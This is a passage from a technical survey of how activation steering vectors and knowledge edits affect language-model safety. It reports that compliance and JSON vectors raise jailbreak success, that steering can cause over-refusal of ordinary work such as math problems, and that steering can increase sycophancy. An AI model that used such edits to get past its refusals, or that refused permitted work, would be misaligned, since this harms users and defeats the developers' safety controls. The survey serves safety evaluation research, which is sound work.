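| Llama-2-7B | 9 → 6 | 61 → 74 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 → 0 | 63 → 69 |
| Gemma-7B | 18 → 1 | 69 → 81 |

Xiong and colleagues then sent the models 400 harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench. Each vector raised the attack success rate on plain requests in all three models. The compliance vector raised it from 2% to 38.5% in Llama-3, and the JSON vector raised it from 0% to 11.5% in Llama-2.

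They also ran an automated attack that repeatedly rewrites each request based on the model's answers. The attack succeeded on 77% of requests to the unsteered Llama-2, compared with 95% when the compliance vector was added and 88.8% with the JSON vector. On Llama-3, the compliance vector raised the success rate from 73% to 93%. On Gemma, the rate reached 93.5% with the compliance vector and 90.3% with the JSON vector.

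Two other automated attacks on Llama-2 had lower success rates, which compliance steering raised from 10% to 20% and from 20% to 34%. The JSON vector raised them by four and six points, but each test used only 50 requests, so these increases are just two and three requests.

The compliance result is not very surprising, even though the training data were harmless. The vector is a refusal vector with its sign reversed, and erasing the refusal direction was already known to stop models from refusing. The choice of strength probably increased compliance with harmful requests further. Xiong and colleagues tuned it on Llama-3 for good answers to harmless questions and a low refusal rate on harmful ones, although a developer who cared about safety would want a high refusal rate on harmful questions. The vector also had almost no room to reduce unnecessary refusals in Llama-3, which refused only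 2% of the harmless requests without it.

The size of the JSON vector's effect on plain requests depends on the judge. When a small refusal classifier scored the answers to harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, the vector lowered the refusal rate by 10 points in Llama-2, 2 in Llama-3 and 15 in Gemma. The drops were 4, 3 and 5 points when a larger judge built for that benchmark scored them. The small classifier may have trouble recognizing refusals written as JSON. It also gave a refusal rate of 25% for the unsteered Llama-3, compared with 86% from the larger judge. The HarmBench result for Llama-2 is more reliable, because the steered model gave harmful answers to 46 of 400 requests (11.5%) and the unsteered model gave none.

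According to the abstract of the conference version of *Steering Externalities*, vectors for truthfulness and reasoning also weaken safety.

### Why would a formatting vector weaken refusal?

Xiong and colleagues give a two-part explanation for why the JSON vector weakens safety even though its training pairs don't involve refusal. The first part concerns activations. A linear classifier can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones at every layer, so they treat refusal as a threshold on a score wᵀh, where h is the activation. Adding αv to h changes the score by αwᵀv. If that change is negative and large enough, the model responds to a harmful prompt as if it were harmless.

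The evidence is a two-dimensional map of Llama-3's activations at layer 30. On this map, adding the compliance vector moved 60.8% of harmful prompts to the harmless side, and adding the JSON vector moved 58.2%.

These figures are too similar to explain the difference in behavior. By the larger judge's scoring, the compliance vector cut the same model's refusals of harmful requests from 86% to 30%, while the JSON vector cut them only to 83%. Crossing the line on the map evidently does not determine whether the model refuses. The map was also made with t-SNE, which distorts distances, and Xiong and colleagues treat it as an illustration.

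The second part concerns the first few tokens, which usually determine whether a model refuses. The researchers compared the steered and unsteered models' next-token probabilities at each point in 125 harmful answers written by another model. The probabilities differed most at the start. But for the JSON vector, a large difference there is expected whether or not it affects safety, because JSON answers begin with different characters from ordinary prose.

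That difference may be the cause. A JSON answer opens with a brace or a code marker, and a refusal opens with words such as "I cannot". A vector that raises the brace's score can make the model choose it over the start of a refusal. The model must then fill in a data structure, and its training text probably contains many such structures with real content and few with refusals. The edit's formula could add to the problem because it gives the largest push to prompts that look least like requests for JSON, which may include many harmful requests.

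Other formatting vectors seem to do less harm. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) studies vectors that an attacker has tampered with and compares them with untampered vectors that produce Spanish, French, lowercase text or bold text. With the untampered vectors, attack success stayed below 11% in seven of eight cases. The exception was lowercase text on Gemma, at 25%. Lowercase steering displaces the capital "I" that usually opens a refusal, but that cannot fully explain the higher rate, because Spanish steering displaces it too.

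Two controls would help separate these explanations. One is to ask for JSON in the prompt, without steering, and count refusals of the same harmful requests. If refusals fall as much as they do with steering, the format is responsible and the vector only reproduces its effect. The other is to add a random vector of the same length at the same layer, which would show how much of the drop in refusals comes from disturbing the activations alone.

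### What plain requests miss

A developer who tested Goyal and Daumé's steered models only on plain requests would have concluded that most of them were safe. An unchanged refusal rate can hide a smaller margin, as in the toy example of an edit at the output. Goyal and Daumé give a similar explanation. They plotted Qwen's activations at layer 20 and found that harmful requests with an adversarial prefix lay close to harmless ones. Steering toward compliance can make the model comply with those requests while it still refuses plain harmful requests, which lie further away.

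We can roughly estimate how much of the pattern this could explain by assuming that the margins in favor of refusal are normally distributed, with the same spread for plain and attacked requests, and that steering lowers every margin equally. On Llama 8B, the linear probe cut safety under attack from 55% to 25%, a shift of 0.80 standard deviations. The same shift would cut safety on plain requests from 97% to 86%, close to the measured 87%. For difference in means, the same calculation predicts 87% on plain requests, but the measured figure was 93%. So some vectors seem to lower all margins about equally, while others seem to reduce safety under attack more than a uniform shift would.

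Steering weakened safety even on plain requests, although Xiong and colleagues describe it as a force multiplier for attacks. In Llama-2, the JSON vector added 11.5 points on plain requests and 11.8 under attack. In Llama-3, the compliance vector added 36.5 points on plain requests but only 20 under attack, partly because the attack already succeeded so often without the vector that the rate had little room to rise. Developers need both tests because either can miss damage that the other detects.

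Like HeadEdit, Goyal and Daumé's vectors acted at a single token position, and they weakened safety mainly under attack. He and colleagues tested HeadEdit only on plain requests, so their tests could have missed a similar loss.

It matters for repairs as well. Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, adjust a steering vector v by minimizing

L(v) = ‖z(v) − z(v_A)‖² on useful prompts + λ‖z(v) − z(0)‖² on harmful prompts

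Here z is the activation at a later layer, v_A is the original vector, and 0 stands for no steering. The adjusted vector should have the same effect as the original on useful prompts and no effect on harmful ones. On Qwen2.5-7B, steering toward corrigibility had raised attack success from 28.7% to 45.0%, and the adjusted vector brought it below the unsteered rate. However, all 320 harmful test requests were plainly worded. Li and Kasneci's repair for trait vectors has stronger support because it also worked on adversarial rewordings it was not trained on.

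A simpler precaution is to include harmful requests when building the vector. Xiong and colleagues used 50 harmless instructions paired with compliance and 50 harmful ones paired with refusal. With this vector, the attack success rate on Llama-3 was 5% for plain requests and 76% under attack, compared with 4% and 73% without steering. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 2% to 1%, so the vector may be safe only because it does very little. Goyal and Daumé's results with similar training examples are also a reason for caution.

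Tests that use a fixed set of adversarial prefixes can miss weaknesses that an attack adapted to the steered model would expose. Goyal and Daumé warn that a vector tuned against known attacks may fail against new ones. Xiong and colleagues advise developers to run adversarial tests with and without steering, and to repeat them whenever the vector, its layers or its strength changes.

### Steering only when a condition is met

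A natural reply to all this is that a developer need not steer on every prompt. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, add a switch to the steering formula:

h′ = h + f(s) αv

The number s is the cosine similarity between the activation h and its projection onto a condition vector c. The function f is 1 if s is on the chosen side of a threshold and 0 otherwise. The researchers find c by comparing activations on two classes of prompts, such as harmful and harmless ones, and a search picks the layer and threshold that best separate the two classes. In Hermes 2 Pro, a model with eight billion weights, the software checked s at layer 7 and switched steering on when s fell below 0.048. Once on, steering continues for the rest of the answer.

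Lee and colleagues used the switch mainly to add refusals to models with weak safety training. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 45.8% to 90.7% in a small Qwen 1.5 model, from 53.1% to 86.2% in OLMo, and from 19.3% to 83.3% in Hermes 2 Pro. Refusals of harmless requests rose by at most 2.2 points. Without the switch, the same refusal vector made the models refuse indiscriminately.

The harmless requests in that test were ordinary instructions, which are easy to tell from harmful ones. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder test. For each model, the researchers collected 50 harmful requests that it had answered and wrote 29 variants of each. Nineteen kept the harmful aim in different wording, five kept the request's structure but asked for something harmless, and five used its alarming words in a harmless question. The table gives the percentage of harmful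 prompts refused, then the percentage of harmless variants not refused.

| Model | Unsteered | Always steered | Conditionally steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 95.6 / 66.8 | 82.5 / 82.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 67.5 / 91.4 |
| Llama 8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 |
| Gemma 4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 | 58.5 / 76.8 |

Making the steering conditional prevented much of the damage but not all of it. Llama's refusal rate on the harmless variants still rose by 26 points, while its MMLU score fell by only 0.07 points. In Goyal and Daumé's terms, conditional steering preserved general specificity but not control specificity.

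The switch can also turn steering on by mistake for prompts unlike those used to set it. *AlphaSteer* (2025) reports that conditional steering reduced accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks to 0% in every model tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, most mathematics problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold, so the model refused to solve them. A stricter condition avoids such mistakes, but *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), which used conditional steering to reduce toxic language, found that a strict switch often left steering off when it was needed.

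These experiments mostly add refusals. Errors in the switch are more dangerous when the vector removes refusals, because wrongly turning it on for a harmful request makes the model less safe, whereas failing to add a refusal leaves the model as safe as it was before. Adversarial prompts make the more dangerous error likely, since they can move the activations of harmful requests close to those of harmless ones, and the switch depends on the same activations. Lee and colleagues removed refusals for chosen categories of request, but they tested this on plain prompts.

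A JSON vector is easier to control because software can turn it on through a setting instead of detecting from the activations when to apply it. That protects users who never ask for JSON. Anyone who asks for JSON, including someone making a harmful request, gets the steered model, so an attack test should cover the model with the setting on.

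## Steering measured across bias, honesty and moral judgement

A model can keep refusing harmful requests while the values in its other answers change. For example, adding a vector to reduce social bias might shift the model's political opinions, and counting refusals would not reveal the change. Anthropic looked for such shifts in 2024. Siu and colleagues later built a much wider set of tests, which they released in September 2025 as SteeringControl and now call SteeringSafety.

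### Anthropic's test of 29 features

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 sparse-autoencoder features related to social bias and political ideology in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The researchers added each feature's direction to the model's activations throughout the question and the answer, at strengths from −20 to 20. For all 29 features, accuracy on MMLU and on a medical test changed little between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range.

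Within the usable range, steering some features also changed results that their labels do not mention. Raising the strength of a feature labeled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, as expected, but also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points. The feature about immigration changed that share by only 3.9 points.

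Part of this may come from the model's training text rather than from steering. People who oppose abortion often hold other conservative views, so a model that has learned to imitate them would link those views. In a preliminary comparison, the researchers changed the model's opinions with written instructions instead of steering and found side effects of similar size.

Two features had more useful effects. Adding "multiple perspectives and balance" at strength 5 lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7% without lowering accuracy on the bias test, BBQ. A neutrality feature reduced bias in all nine categories, with a slight loss of accuracy. BBQ lets the model answer that a question cannot be settled from the information given, so a feature that makes the model more hesitant would lower its bias score, but would also lower its accuracy where the text contains the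 answer.

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) summarizes these results as less bias but worse performance. Anthropic, however, says that most of the performance loss occurs outside the usable range, and considers the unpredictable side effects a bigger obstacle. Anthropic's reading fits the numbers, at least on the two ability tests it ran.

### What SteeringSafety covers

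SteeringSafety has 18 datasets in seven areas: refusal, bias, hallucination, social behavior, reasoning, honesty (termed "epistemic integrity" in the benchmark) and normative judgement (moral and political questions). Siu and colleagues count nine areas because they split bias into explicit and implicit, and hallucination into intrinsic and extrinsic. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict a text the user supplied, while extrinsic ones are claims that neither the text nor the training data supports.

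The main experiments steer only refusal, bias and hallucination. The other four areas serve to catch side effects. The models are Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with five methods:

| Method | How it finds the direction | What it does to activations | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | Difference in means | Erases the direction | All layers, all tokens |
| ACE | Difference in means | Resets the component to a baseline | One layer, all tokens |
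| CAA | Difference in means, on multiple-choice prompts | Adds the vector | One layer, tokens after the user's prompt |
| PCA | Main direction of variation | Adds the vector | One layer, all tokens |
| LAT | Main direction of variation between random pairs | Adds the vector | Several layers, all tokens |

For each method, model and target, a search tries layers from 25% to 80% of the model's depth. For methods that add a vector, it also tries whole-number strengths from −3 to 3. The search keeps the setting that does best on the target. In the standard version, it first discards any setting that changes the model's next-token predictions on ordinary prompts too much, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

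Success on the target is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves:

effectiveness = average of (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

When a gain is divided by the room for improvement, a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 counts as 50%, and so does a rise from 0.20 to 0.60. Siu and colleagues deliberately leave the entanglement score, which sums up the side effects, in raw points. Otherwise, a one-point gain on a test where the model already scored 99% would count as much as a rise from 0 to 100%.

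### From a refusal vector to moral judgement

The refusal experiment steers models to answer harmful requests, as an attacker who can edit activations might. Its purpose here is to show which other behaviors depend on the same directions. Before steering, each of the three models answered fewer than 5% of the harmful requests. With DIM at layer 12, Llama answered 79.5% of those in the validation set.

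The table gives the side effects of each kind of steering in percentage points, averaged over the three models and five methods in the standard version.

| Area affected | Steering against refusal | Steering against hallucination | Steering against bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | target | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | target | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | target |
| Social behavior | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
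| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Honesty | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Moral judgement | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

The bottom row comes from a single test, in which the model answers 750 questions about short ethical dilemmas. (Political views belong to the same area, but the table omits them because neither direction counts as an improvement.) Steering against refusal lowered accuracy on the dilemmas in some runs and raised it in others. The losses alone give a root average square of 9.3 points and the gains 2.7, which combine as

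√(9.3² + 2.7²) = 9.7

Losses make up about 92% of the squared total (9.3² / 9.7²), and the largest was 26 points. The vector that removes refusal thus also made the models worse at telling right from wrong, at least on this test.

The average of 9.7 probably understates the effect of steering when it works. It covers 14 runs because no DIM setting for Gemma passed the filter. Only five of the 14 raised the answer rate on harmful validation prompts above 7%. If those five caused all the change in moral judgement, their typical effect would be about 16 points.

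### The largest side effects

Social behavior changed most, with scores dropping by as much as 76 points. Its four tests measure sycophancy, favoring the developer's own products, claiming human traits, and trying to keep the user talking by posing as a friend. In the first release of the benchmark, Siu and colleagues noted that earlier work on removing refusal had checked for side effects mainly in reasoning and in a test of common misconceptions. Siu and colleagues also found little change in these areas, which were among the least affected.

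These social tests may partly measure refusal. A model that declines to claim feelings, or to agree with a false belief, is doing something close to refusing. Joad and colleagues found that directions for different kinds of refusal overlap. Siu and colleagues suspect a deeper cause in how the model interprets prompts, but they make no causal claim.

Steering against hallucination also shifted the models' political views, from 25 points toward the right to 28 points toward the left depending on the model. It had little success against hallucination itself. With every method, each of the three models avoided extrinsic hallucination on at most 15% of validation questions. Siu and colleagues also tested two smaller Qwen models, and steering made its target worse in 7 of the 45 combinations of method, target and Qwen size.

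The entanglement score counts gains and losses alike, so a later version of the paper separates them. Excluding the target and the political test, 515 changes were harmful, 343 beneficial and 132 zero. The harmful changes were larger and account for 84% of the sum of squared changes.

Honesty under refusal steering is the one exception, with gains making up 70% of the squared total. These gains may not be an improvement, because in one of the two honesty tests the model must rephrase a user's opinion and is marked down for altering the meaning. A safety-trained model fails that test if it softens an offensive opinion, so a model could score higher by becoming more willing to repeat anything.

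Another experiment steered the models toward better answers on the ethical dilemmas. Qwen hardly improved, Gemma improved moderately, and Llama gained up to 21.2 points. But when steered with either ACE or CAA, Llama also became more biased on both bias tests and made more extrinsic hallucinations, although it contradicted supplied texts less often.

Steering against bias or hallucination changed the rate of harmful answers by less than one point, the smallest changes in the table. These results need the most caution as evidence that such vectors leave refusal intact, because the benchmark uses plainly worded requests, which missed most of the damage from Goyal and Daumé's vectors.

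### Fewer layers, or fewer prompts

DIM and ACE use the same kind of direction but apply it differently, so comparing them gives some evidence on whether editing fewer layers helps. On Qwen2.5-7B, DIM raised the answer rate on harmful validation prompts to 77.7% and ACE to 60.8%. Siu and colleagues report a ratio of effectiveness to entanglement of 4.6 for DIM and 9.7 for ACE. If test results were close to validation results, DIM's higher answer rate came with side effects averaging about 17 points, compared with about 6 for ACE.

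Besides acting at different numbers of layers, DIM and ACE set the activations' component along the refusal direction to different values. Suppose this component averages 2 on harmless prompts and 6 on harmful ones. DIM sets both to 0. ACE sets both to 2, the harmless average, so activations on a typical harmless prompt hardly change. This could explain ACE's better ratio even if both methods acted at one layer. ACE's advantage varies with the model, and on the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen, DIM had the slightly better ratio, 4.7 against 4.0.

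SteeringSafety does not directly test whether later layers are safer. The search picks each layer for its effect on the target, and the chosen layers vary widely. For Llama, they range from layer 8 for some bias vectors to layer 24 for one hallucination vector.

The other option is to limit when steering is applied. Siu and colleagues replaced the filter with Lee and colleagues' conditional switch, which turns steering on only for prompts that resemble the target. The table shows the percentage of harmful validation prompts that Llama answered in each version.

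| Method | With the filter | Without it | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | 79.5 | 79.5 | 79.5 |
| ACE | 64.5 | 64.5 | 63.9 |
| LAT | 1.2 | 57.8 | 57.8 |
| PCA | 6.6 | 52.4 | 52.4 |
| CAA | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

For LAT and PCA, the filter had removed every setting that worked, and the switch made those settings usable again. CAA failed in all three versions, so any lack of side effects is little evidence of whether it is a local method. Its vector came from asking the model whether an instruction is harmful, which may be a different question from whether to refuse it.

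In the benchmark's first release, which covered only Qwen and Llama, conditional steering gave most of the best trade-offs between effectiveness and side effects. It often reduced side effects considerably with only a small loss of effectiveness on the target behavior. That result depends on the switch activating for the right prompts. For refusal on Llama with DIM, the switch was nearly perfect, with an F1 score of 0.997, where 1 means no missed prompts and no false alarms. For extrinsic hallucination on Gemma, F1 was only 0.70 to 0.78.

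The improvement also follows partly from the design. Questions about abortion or a user's feelings don't resemble harmful requests, so steering stays off and the score cannot change. When steering is on, the model may be as sycophantic or as poor at moral judgement as it is with constant steering. Testing this would require prompts that trigger steering and also measure these traits, such as a harmful request from a user who is looking for agreement.

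### What these tests can measure

Most of the value tests are multiple choice, and the model answers with one token, so a changed answer can reflect a change in the model's values or in how it handles the format. Format problems were especially bad on the standard version of the political test, where steered Llama gave neither of the two permitted answers 67% of the time, and steered Gemma 35% of the time. Siu and colleagues first left out Llama's political results, but they now compare the probabilities of the two answer letters, whether or not the model would write either. A shift of 28 points on this measure might barely change what a user reads.

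Invalid answers were much rarer on the ethical dilemmas, at 3.4% for Llama, 2.0% for Gemma and none for Qwen. But these are averages over 25 runs, so Llama's 644 invalid answers could in principle nearly all come from one run of 750 questions. A general loss of ability is a less likely explanation for the drop in moral judgement, because reasoning scores changed by only about one point.

Even valid answers can be hard to interpret. In Anthropic's study, steering with the political neutrality feature raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%. The researchers took this as a sign of neutrality, but a model choosing at random between two options would also score 50%. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* describes a related problem with bias scores. In models that had only been pretrained, steering against stereotypes suppressed stereotyped outputs. In fine-tuned models, it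 mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, and the aggregate score did not show this difference.

The social tests use free answers, which are closer to ordinary use but need a judge. Siu and colleagues checked their judges for refusal and extrinsic hallucination against people on 100 answers each, and found 96% and 93% agreement. For the social tests they rely on an earlier comparison, in which the judge's agreement with people averaged 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The refusal judge scored 0.92. The benchmark's largest side effects therefore come from its least reliable measurements, and Siu and colleagues advise reading them as trends. A drop of 76 points is too large for judge errors alone to explain, but differences of a few points between methods could be noise, since each social test has only about 110 prompts.

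Answers also stop after 64 tokens, and the models cannot reason before answering. A model might begin by agreeing with a user and raise an objection only after the cutoff, so the judge would never see it.

SteeringSafety also has no results on how steering toward more refusal affects honesty or moral judgement, although developers who want a more cautious model are more likely to use steering than those who want to remove its refusals. Siu and colleagues left this direction out on the grounds that it makes models refuse everything and that harmful answers were already rare. Both reasons are weaker than they look, because conditional steering has added refusals while rarely making models refuse ordinary requests, and adversarially worded requests would draw enough harmful answers to leave plenty of room for improvement.

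## Editing facts in the middle layers

A knowledge edit is meant to be narrower than a steering vector, changing only one fact. The leading methods rewrite weights in one or a few MLP blocks well before the output, so many later layers process the edit's effects.

### A matrix as a memory

ROME and other locate-and-edit methods treat the last matrix W of an MLP block as a memory that maps keys to values. When the model processes "Space Needle", the key at the last token of the name retrieves a value that later layers can use to answer questions about the building.

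Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, describe two stages. The first, causal tracing, changes activations at different tokens and layers to find where a change most affects the answer. That place is often the last token of the subject's name, in an MLP block. In the second stage, software finds a value v\* that makes the model give the new answer. It then computes a change Δ to W that stores v\* under the subject's key k\*. Many methods choose Δ by solving the same problem:

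minimize Σᵢ ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − vᵢ‖² + λ Σⱼ ‖Δkⱼ‖²

The first sum covers the facts to change. The second covers keys from other text, usually sampled from a source such as Wikipedia, whose values should stay as they are. The number λ sets the balance. For a single fact, letting λ shrink toward zero gives ROME's rank-one update:

Δ = (v\* − Wk\*) aᵀ, where a = C⁻¹k\* / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The matrix C is the sum of kⱼkⱼᵀ over the sampled keys, so it reflects which directions are common in ordinary text. For any key k, the edit changes the output of W by (v\* − Wk\*) multiplied by aᵀk. This multiplier is 1 for k\*, so the memory returns v\* for the edited subject. For any other key, it is the share of the edit that also applies to that key. The factor C⁻¹ turns the vector a away from common directions, which reduces the unintended change for the keys that occur most often.

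MEMIT, by the same research group, stores many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers so that no single matrix has to change very much. It first works out what the activation at the last of these layers should be. With five layers, the first makes a fifth of the necessary change. The method measures what is still missing before it updates each later layer. The second layer makes a quarter of the remaining change, the third layer makes one third, the fourth makes half, and the last makes the rest.

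AlphaEdit adds a stricter form of protection by replacing Δ with ΔP, where P is a projection that removes the directions in which the protected keys mainly lie. If Pkⱼ = 0 for a protected key kⱼ, then ΔPkⱼ = 0, so the edit cannot change that key's value however large Δ is. In a real model, protected keys usually have small components in nearly every direction, including those P keeps, so the protection is approximate.

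### One edit and three keys

A memory whose keys and values are pairs of numbers illustrates these formulas. The first number of a value counts in favor of "Seattle" and the second in favor of "Chicago". W is the identity matrix, so each value initially equals its key. The edit moves the Space Needle to Chicago by setting v\* to (0, 1). The sampled text contains the key for another Seattle landmark 99 times and each of the other two keys once.

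| Subject | Key and original value | After a plain update | After ROME | After AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Another Seattle landmark | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) | (0.78, 0.62) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| A Chicago building | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1.30, −0.30) | (1.33, −0.33) |

The plain update does not use C and sets a equal to k\*. The second landmark's key has a similarity of 0.8 to k\*, so 80% of the edit also applies to that landmark, and the model places it in Chicago too. ROME reduces this unintended effect to 2%. AlphaEdit, which in this example protects only the second landmark's key, reduces it to zero.

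Both methods protect the common key but not the rare one. To store the new value without changing the second landmark, a must point partly away from that landmark's key. That direction happens to overlap with the Chicago building's key, so the model now places the building in Seattle. The two-dimensional example exaggerates the problem, because a real key has thousands of numbers, which leaves far more room for an edit that avoids nearby facts. Still, these methods protect the text in their sample, and they protect other text only if its keys are similar.

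That could affect refusals, because a sample from an encyclopedia contains few harmful requests, so the objective does little to preserve the model's responses to them. Developers could add harmful requests to the protected set, as some steering methods included refusals in their training examples.

### What the locality tests ask

CounterFact, the dataset released with ROME, tests locality with neighboring subjects. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an edit changes one researcher's employer from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). When prompted for the employer of another person at the Illinois institute, the model passes if it gives the old institution a higher probability than the new one. Because the test compares only these two answers, it would catch the error about the second landmark in the toy example but miss a change to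 a third answer.

Other tests compare the edited model's answers with a reference answer, but Liu and colleagues found that this can measure the wrong thing. They gave an unedited Llama-3-8B 2,000 locality questions from the ZsRE dataset, and its answers agreed with the reference on only 33% of them. Even on those, strict matching scored the model at 0.5% because it worded its answers differently. A looser score, the share of answer tokens that match, was 40.6% on the questions where the model agreed with the reference and 37.6% on the rest. Because this score hardly depends on whether the model knows the answer, it can't show whether an edit has damaged that knowledge. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing the model's output probabilities before and after the edit instead, which requires no reference answer.

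RippleEdits, another benchmark, tests how an edit affects related facts. If an edit changes who someone's mother is, the model may also need to change its answer about that person's siblings, but not its answer about their job. This makes locality harder to define, because some changes beyond the edited fact are desirable.

*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which combines RippleEdits with three other datasets, shows that both kinds of error remain common. With ROME on Llama-3-8B, the share of questions answered with the edited fact rose from 22% to 99%. But portability, which measures whether the model can use the new fact in further reasoning, reached only 58%, and locality, which measures whether unrelated answers stay the same, was 42%. On Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, ROME's locality was 50% and 41%, and MEMIT's was between 37% and 44% on all three models. An older method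 called Knowledge Neurons scored about 95% for locality, but a method that changes nothing would score 100%, and Knowledge Neurons left the share of successful edits slightly lower than before.

### Edits that only seem to work

Papers before 2025 usually report near-perfect results. For example, ROME changed the answer in 99.8% of cases on the small model GPT-2 XL. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun et al., 2025) tested six methods on questions that each model had originally answered wrongly. The average success rate on Llama-2-7B was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in standard tests.

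Much of the gap comes from teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token of the answer from the correct earlier tokens, whatever it would have written itself. If the new answer is "Horacio Coppola", a model that gets the first word wrong can still score well on the second. The standard test also stops once the output is as long as the correct answer, so it misses anything the model adds afterwards. Scores fell most under realistic scoring for GRACE and WISE, because their edited models often gave the right answer and then continued with false information. ROME and MEMIT scored above the average, at 58.5% and 55.2%.

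*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) questions even edits that appear successful. Standard tests contain no negative examples, such as questions with a "not" in them, so a model can pass by giving the new answer whenever the subject appears. When tests included negation and fact-checking questions, even leading methods often relied on such shortcuts. These shortcuts are also side effects that weaken locality, because the model has learned to say "Chicago" near "Space Needle" even when the question calls for a different answer.

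### What many edits add up to

A single factual edit usually leaves general ability intact. Real use would require many edits, each applied to the already edited model, and the damage accumulates. If each edit disturbs an unrelated value by 1%, 100 edits disturb it by about 10% when their directions are random, because the disturbances partly cancel, and by 100% when they all push the same way. Edits computed by the same formula for similar sentences may well share directions, so the true growth probably lies between these two cases.

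The damage can build up quickly. In realistic tests by Yang and colleagues, the average success rate fell to about 10% after 1,000 sequential edits. Scores on general-ability tests such as MMLU can fall even faster. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made sequential edits to Llama-2-7B-Chat with facts from CounterFact. With ROME, the MMLU score fell from 45.2% to 44.2% after 20 edits, 27.0% after 50, and 0.1% after 100. Guessing would give 25%, so a score near zero means the model had stopped producing usable answers. After 10,000 edits, the models they tested returned empty text or random characters.

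Results conflict on whether AlphaEdit's protection helps here, where it should help most. *Beyond Memorization*, a 2025 study of medical knowledge editing, reports that AlphaEdit preserved most general ability after 100 sequential edits, while Llama models edited with MEMIT collapsed. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B and found the reverse. AlphaEdit reduced the model's MMLU score from 62.8% to 27.5%, close to guessing, while MEMIT reduced it only to 60.5%. On Mistral-7B, MEMIT also reduced the score to the level of guessing.

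The number of edits could explain part of this disagreement. So could Anand's use of 20,000 text samples, instead of the usual 100,000, to estimate the statistics of ordinary keys. Both methods used the same statistics, but AlphaEdit's projection may depend on them more. Edit success was 100% and locality was normal on the standard tests, even in the three pairings of model and method that collapsed.

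Anand also found damage that MMLU misses. The test asks about a fact that no edit touched and adds a passage asserting a different answer. It then computes

M = log P(answer in the passage) − log P(remembered answer)

A high M means that the model relies on the passage, and a low M means that it relies on its memory. A good model should use whichever source is right for each fact, so M should vary widely from fact to fact. After MEMIT, the spread of M on passages with false claims was 62% of its original size, compared with 98% after random weight changes of matched size. The edited model's confidence also predicted less accurately whether it had chosen the right source. MEMIT reduced this accuracy slightly more than random changes strong enough to lower MMLU to 37.3%, even though MEMIT hardly affected MMLU.

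After the edits, the model's accuracy at answering questions with retrieved documents fell from 59.2% to 45.4%. The test was deliberately hard, since every question came with a correct, an outdated and a misleading document. Even so, the result shows that a model can keep its general ability while getting worse at judging facts that nobody edited. A good MMLU score is therefore weak evidence that the model still refuses harmful requests.

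### Safety after harmless facts

If a model becomes less safe after editing, at least three factors could be responsible: the content of the edits, the number of edits, and the layers they change. Studies often vary two of these at once or leave out the comparison needed to separate their effects.

Li, Liu and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the number of edits, because the facts they edited had no obvious link to harm. They tested base and safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and their safety table covers five editing methods: ROME, MEMIT, PMET, MEND and Knowledge Neurons. PMET is a relative of MEMIT, and MEND uses a second network to predict weight changes. The table below shows results for the safety-trained versions as percentages, with MMLU scores from the same study for comparison.

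| Model and method | Edits | MMLU | TruthfulQA | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0 | 45.2 | 30.2 | 51.8 |
| with ROME | 20 | 44.2 | 29.1 | 48.7 |
| with ROME | 50 | 27.0 | 25.0 | 49.6 |
| with ROME | 100 | 0.1 | 29.7 | 51.4 |
| with MEMIT | 50 | 46.8 | 28.2 | 51.5 |
| with MEMIT | 100 | 44.9 | 24.7 | 49.0 |
| with MEND | 1,000 | 47.3 | 29.5 | 50.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0 | 53.5 | 39.2 | 49.0 |
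| with ROME | 20 | 53.1 | 38.7 | 47.4 |
| with ROME | 50 | 41.2 | 26.4 | 45.0 |
| with MEMIT | 50 | 53.3 | 38.1 | 47.7 |
| with MEMIT | 100 | 0.0 | 23.5 | 58.4 |

They conclude that a few dozen edits can compromise safety. The figures support a weaker claim, because neither test measures refusal, and a model could do well on both while still answering every harmful request. TruthfulQA consists of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. In ToxiGen, the model classifies statements about social groups as hateful or not.

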